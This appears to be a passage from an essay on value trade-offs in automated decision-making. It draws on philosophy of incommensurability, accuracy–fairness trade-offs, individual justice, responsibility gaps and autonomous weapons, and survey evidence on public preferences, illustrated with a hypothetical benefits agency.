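Some philosophers think that for certain choices, no rate of exchange between the values involved could be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls two options incommensurable if neither is better than the other and they aren't equally good. The philosopher Joseph Raz's example is a choice between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist, where neither seems better. If they were equally good, a slight improvement to the legal career would make it the better choice,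 but it doesn't seem to. The philosopher Ruth Chang named this the "small improvement argument".

The same argument applies to the agency. Suppose a fast design decides each claim in 60 minutes but gives the claimant nobody to talk to, while a slow design takes three weeks but has a caseworker listen to every claimant. An official may judge that neither is better overall, and that cutting the fast design's time to 55 minutes would improve it without making it better than the slow one. If the official is right, the two designs were not equally good, because if they had been, the five-minute cut would have made the fast one better. In that case, no exchange rate between speed and being heard can rank them correctly.

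Not everyone accepts that the designs are incomparable. The official may lack information that would show which is better. John Broome and others argue that "better" is vague, as "bald" is, so there may be no definite answer about which design is better. Chang accepts that neither design is better and that they aren't equal, but thinks they can still be comparable by being "on a par". Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither was more creative, and they worked in such different fields that it would be a mistake to call them equally creative. But we can imagine a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the one before, and ends with somebody plainly less creative than Mozart. Chang argues that such a small step can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart must be comparable with Michelangelo too.

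The agency can choose sensibly without resolving this dispute. It can reject any design that is worse than another on every value, or that gains very little on one value and loses a great deal on another, such as a design that saves five minutes but doubles wrongful refusals. Among the rest, it may have more than one reasonable choice. Wlodek Rabinowicz counts two options as on a par if it is rationally permissible to prefer either. The agency still has to be consistent over time. If it switched from the 55-minute design to the slow one, and later from the slow one to the 60-minute design, it could defend each change but would end up with a worse version of what it had at the start.

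Wang (2025) argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that AI agents built to optimise several objectives can't identify incommensurable options. For instance, a weighted sum of speed and fairness always ranks one design above another or scores them equally. An agent that relied on this sum would choose between them without alerting anyone that the choice was hard.

### When the trade-off is only apparent

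Two measurements can conflict even when the values behind them don't. Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining deliberation*, examines the supposed trade-offs between accuracy and fairness and between accuracy and interpretability. The formal argument for them is short. Let H be all the models that designers could choose, F the models in H that meet a fairness condition, and L(h) the prediction error of model h. Then

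min L(h) for h in F ≥ min L(h) for h in H

because the best model in part of a set can't beat the best in the whole set. The same holds if F contains the interpretable models. The condition costs nothing if one of the most accurate models already meets it, as Rudin argues is often the case with interpretability. Even when it does raise the model's error, Fazelpour argues, the resulting decisions may be no less accurate.

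Two values can seem to conflict because the designers measured the wrong thing. If the American healthcare software had chosen more of the sicker Black patients, it would have predicted costs less accurately but found people who needed care more accurately, so fairness and useful accuracy would have improved together. A measure of interpretability can also fail to capture what designers want from it. They may use a simple model to win people's trust, but Fazelpour cites a study in which people lost trust in predictions once they saw that a simple decision tree had produced them.

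It can also happen when the model is only one part of the process. In an example from Fazelpour, half of the cases are of type 1 and half of type 2, and a lower number means better predictions:

| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 alone | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Model 2 alone | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Person alone | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Model 1 on type 1, person on type 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.475 |
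| Model 2 on type 1, person on type 2 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Model 1 predicts best on its own, but Model 2 works better with a person because it does best on the cases where that person is weakest. Alex John London holds that accuracy should come before interpretability in medicine. Even a hospital that agrees with him may do best with a less accurate model that its doctors understand, if they combine its predictions with their own judgement.

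Trade-offs can also change over time. A lender may equalise approval rates between groups by lending to people who can't repay. This looks fairer at first, but defaults then damage the borrowers' credit scores and can widen the gap between the groups. An update that raises a model's average accuracy can also lead to worse decisions if it adds errors in the cases where staff had learned to rely on the model.

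Fazelpour accepts that some conflicts are real. Letting more people contest a decision can improve it but also delay it. Better measurement wouldn't resolve the COMPAS dispute if the groups' true rates of reoffending differ.

*The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics* (Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues, 2019) separates strict trade-offs, in which more of one value always means less of another, from tensions that current technology or institutions create. The Nuffield Foundation report also describes false dilemmas, in which people overlook an option that avoids the sacrifice. An official who thinks the only options are caseworkers and full automation faces a false dilemma. The conflict between accuracy and explainability may be temporary, but the conflict between some definitions of fairness is mathematical and will remain.

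When the trade-off is strict, somebody has to choose between the values. If it isn't, an organisation can either use the technology now and accept a loss, or wait and pay for research that might avoid it. If the benefits agency waited two years, keeping its caseworkers while it looked for something better than selective automation, it would give up $7.6m and make 8,800 avoidable errors. Whittlestone and colleagues criticise a British parliamentary committee for ignoring the losses that waiting can cause. The committee had called it unacceptable to deploy AI that substantially affects someone's life unless it can fully explain its decisions. Applied strictly, that principle would rule out a diagnostic system that saves lives but can't do this.

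### Whether a human decision matters in itself

In all these comparisons, keeping a person in the decision counts as worthwhile only if it improves the result. Some philosophers and lawyers think a human decision can be worth having even when it is no more accurate.

The computer scientist Reuben Binns bases one such argument on "individual justice", the idea that a decision-maker should judge each case on its own merits instead of generalising from other cases. Software that learns from past claims can't do this, however accurate it becomes, because its predictions come from other people's cases. Binns argues that only human judgement can provide individual justice, though he recognises that such justice may conflict with consistency and other kinds of fairness.

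If he is right, selective automation has a drawback that the agency's figures omit. The 80,000 claimants whose cases the software decides get fewer wrong decisions than caseworkers would give them, but they get no individual judgement. Adding a caseworker who confirms each result in five seconds wouldn't provide it either. However, people generalise too. When a caseworker doubts a claimant's story, it is usually because of experience with other claimants. A person can still notice when a generalisation doesn't fit, as the assessor could when an amputee's form included a question about foot problems.

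The case for a human decision is strongest when the decision is to kill. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in 2013 that machines should not have the power of life and death over people because they lack morality and mortality. On this view, a weapon that chooses its own human targets violates their dignity, because it treats them as patterns in data and nobody considers whether they should die. Greater accuracy wouldn't answer this objection. Critics reply that artillery also kills people whom nobody has considered individually. But an officer at least decides where and when to fire, and can call off the attack if civilians appear.

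Another argument is about who should answer for the harm. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap", because neither their makers nor their operators can predict or control their behaviour well enough to be blamed for it. In 2007 Robert Sparrow applied this to autonomous weapons, arguing that if one commits a war crime, it is unfair to blame the programmer or the commander, who didn't choose that act, and pointless to punish the machine. He concluded that using these weapons is unethical, because a just war requires that somebody can answer for the deaths.

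In practice, the responsibility gap is often smaller. Robodebt's main fault was a rule that officials chose, and some of them knew it was probably unlawful. Even when nobody could have predicted a particular error, the organisation took a risk by deploying the system, and the law can make it pay without proof of fault. Payment may not satisfy a victim who wants someone to admit wrongdoing. Adding a reviewer with no real power only creates a moral crumple zone and leaves the gap open.

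### A human decision or a better one

The legal scholar Aziz Huq rejects a general right to a human decision. According to *Hardwiring Hercules?* (Cox, 2026), he instead proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" that takes account of due process, privacy and equality, and thinks the important question is when and how people should take part. The conditions he adds to calibration are essential, because the benefits agency's software could have perfectly calibrated confidence scores and, under full automation, still get 11% of group B's claims wrong.

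Requiring a human decision can also make people less safe. If Waymo's crash figures are roughly right, a law that reserved driving for people would cause many avoidable deaths and injuries. Individual justice doesn't justify such a law, since driving doesn't involve judging what anyone deserves.

With weapons, saving lives and respecting dignity may conflict directly. Suppose soldiers would wrongly kill ten civilians in an operation and an autonomous weapon would wrongly kill six. Banning the weapon would then lead to four more deaths. A supporter of the ban has to accept those deaths or deny that anyone can know the weapon would kill only six. Doubting the estimate is reasonable, because tests can't reproduce everything that happens in a battle and one fault could affect every weapon that runs the same software. But better evidence could remove the justification for a ban based on these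 doubts, though not for one based on dignity.

Cox challenges both sides of the debate over human and machine decisions. Supporters of human judges often say that judges, unlike machines, can explain their decisions, and they want the stated reasons to be the ones that produced the decision. Cox argues that even an honest judge often can't meet this standard because of "normative uncertainty", or doubt about what one ought to do rather than about the facts.

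For example, suppose a caseworker thinks a strict reading of "good cause" for a late claim is 60% likely to be right. If wrongly applying the strict reading would leave a family without food, and wrongly applying a lenient one would cost the agency $100, the lenient reading is the sensible choice. The caseworker will then write that the claimant had good cause, and will probably not mention that the lenient reading seemed more likely to be wrong than right.

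Cox thinks the same uncertainty weakens the claim that people are owed only a better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it. That claim assumes somebody knows what "better" means. Designers usually have to give a machine its objective in advance. If they build in the strict reading because it is probably right, the software will apply it even when a mistake would be disastrous. Designers could reduce this problem by having the software allow for the stakes, as the caseworker did, or send such cases to a person, but either way they would have to notice the uncertainty beforehand.

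### Who should choose

Designers often make these choices by default when they set a threshold or decide how much weight to give an error. Whittlestone and colleagues would involve the public in choosing between values. The Nuffield Foundation report suggests that small groups of citizens, guided through the arguments by experts and moderators, look for trade-offs that respect the rights of the people affected. Those rights matter because a vote alone wouldn't protect a minority. Group A files nine times as many of the benefits agency's claims as group B, and could outvote it. The public also needs to know how a system works in practice. If a panel prefers accuracy to interpretability without asking what the designers measured or how staff will use the model, its choice may not lead to more accurate decisions.

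Surveys are a cheaper way to find out what people want, but they give participants little chance to examine the arguments. *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues, 2026) reports an online survey of 777 people in the United States, conducted between April and August 2025. Each participant rated how acceptable it would be for people or an automated system to make one type of decision.

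| Decision | Found human decisions acceptable | Found automated decisions acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Job applications | 75.8% | 44.3% |
| Mortgages | 72.5% | 46.2% |
| Medical insurance | 49% | 48% |
| Prison sentences | 45.7% | 32.9% |

Participants preferred human decisions in every case except insurance, where the difference was not statistically significant. Fewer than half accepted decisions about prison sentences even when a human made them, perhaps because the scenario based sentence length on the risk of reoffending.

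Many participants valued human decision-makers for what they could add, such as recognising an applicant's social skills or understanding that someone had changed, but at least one thought any final decision by a machine was bad. The ratings therefore don't show how many participants wanted a human decision for its own sake and how many expected it to be better.

Bosri and colleagues also asked participants to choose between accuracy, fairness, privacy and protection against manipulation. Between 68% and 80%, depending on the scenario, preferred a more accurate system even if it was moderately or strongly biased. But the example of bias was a preference for people with brown hair, and participants might have chosen differently if the bias had been racial. The only unbiased system was also highly inaccurate.

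Priorities changed with the type of decision. In hiring, 76% of participants put fairness ahead of the privacy of the people whose data trained the system, while in mortgages 60% put privacy first. This is evidence against weighing these values the same way in every type of decision. The paper also describes participants as broadly willing to accept inaccuracy to prevent manipulation, but its figures contradict this, as between 60% and 74% chose accuracy.

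None of the survey's choices involved speed or cost, so the benefits agency can't use it to learn how long claimants would be willing to wait for a human decision or how much taxpayers would be willing to pay for one.

People's preference for a trade-off doesn't justify it. Participants who accepted bias in return for accuracy didn't give a lender the right to discriminate. People may also prefer something because they misunderstand it, and Bosri and colleagues found that some participants believed automated systems could handle large amounts of data without error. The agency could learn more by offering claimants a real choice between the software's answer today and a caseworker's in three weeks. But a claimant whose rent is due on Friday may choose the software only because they can't wait, and the agency couldn't take that as agreement that the software treats them fairly.
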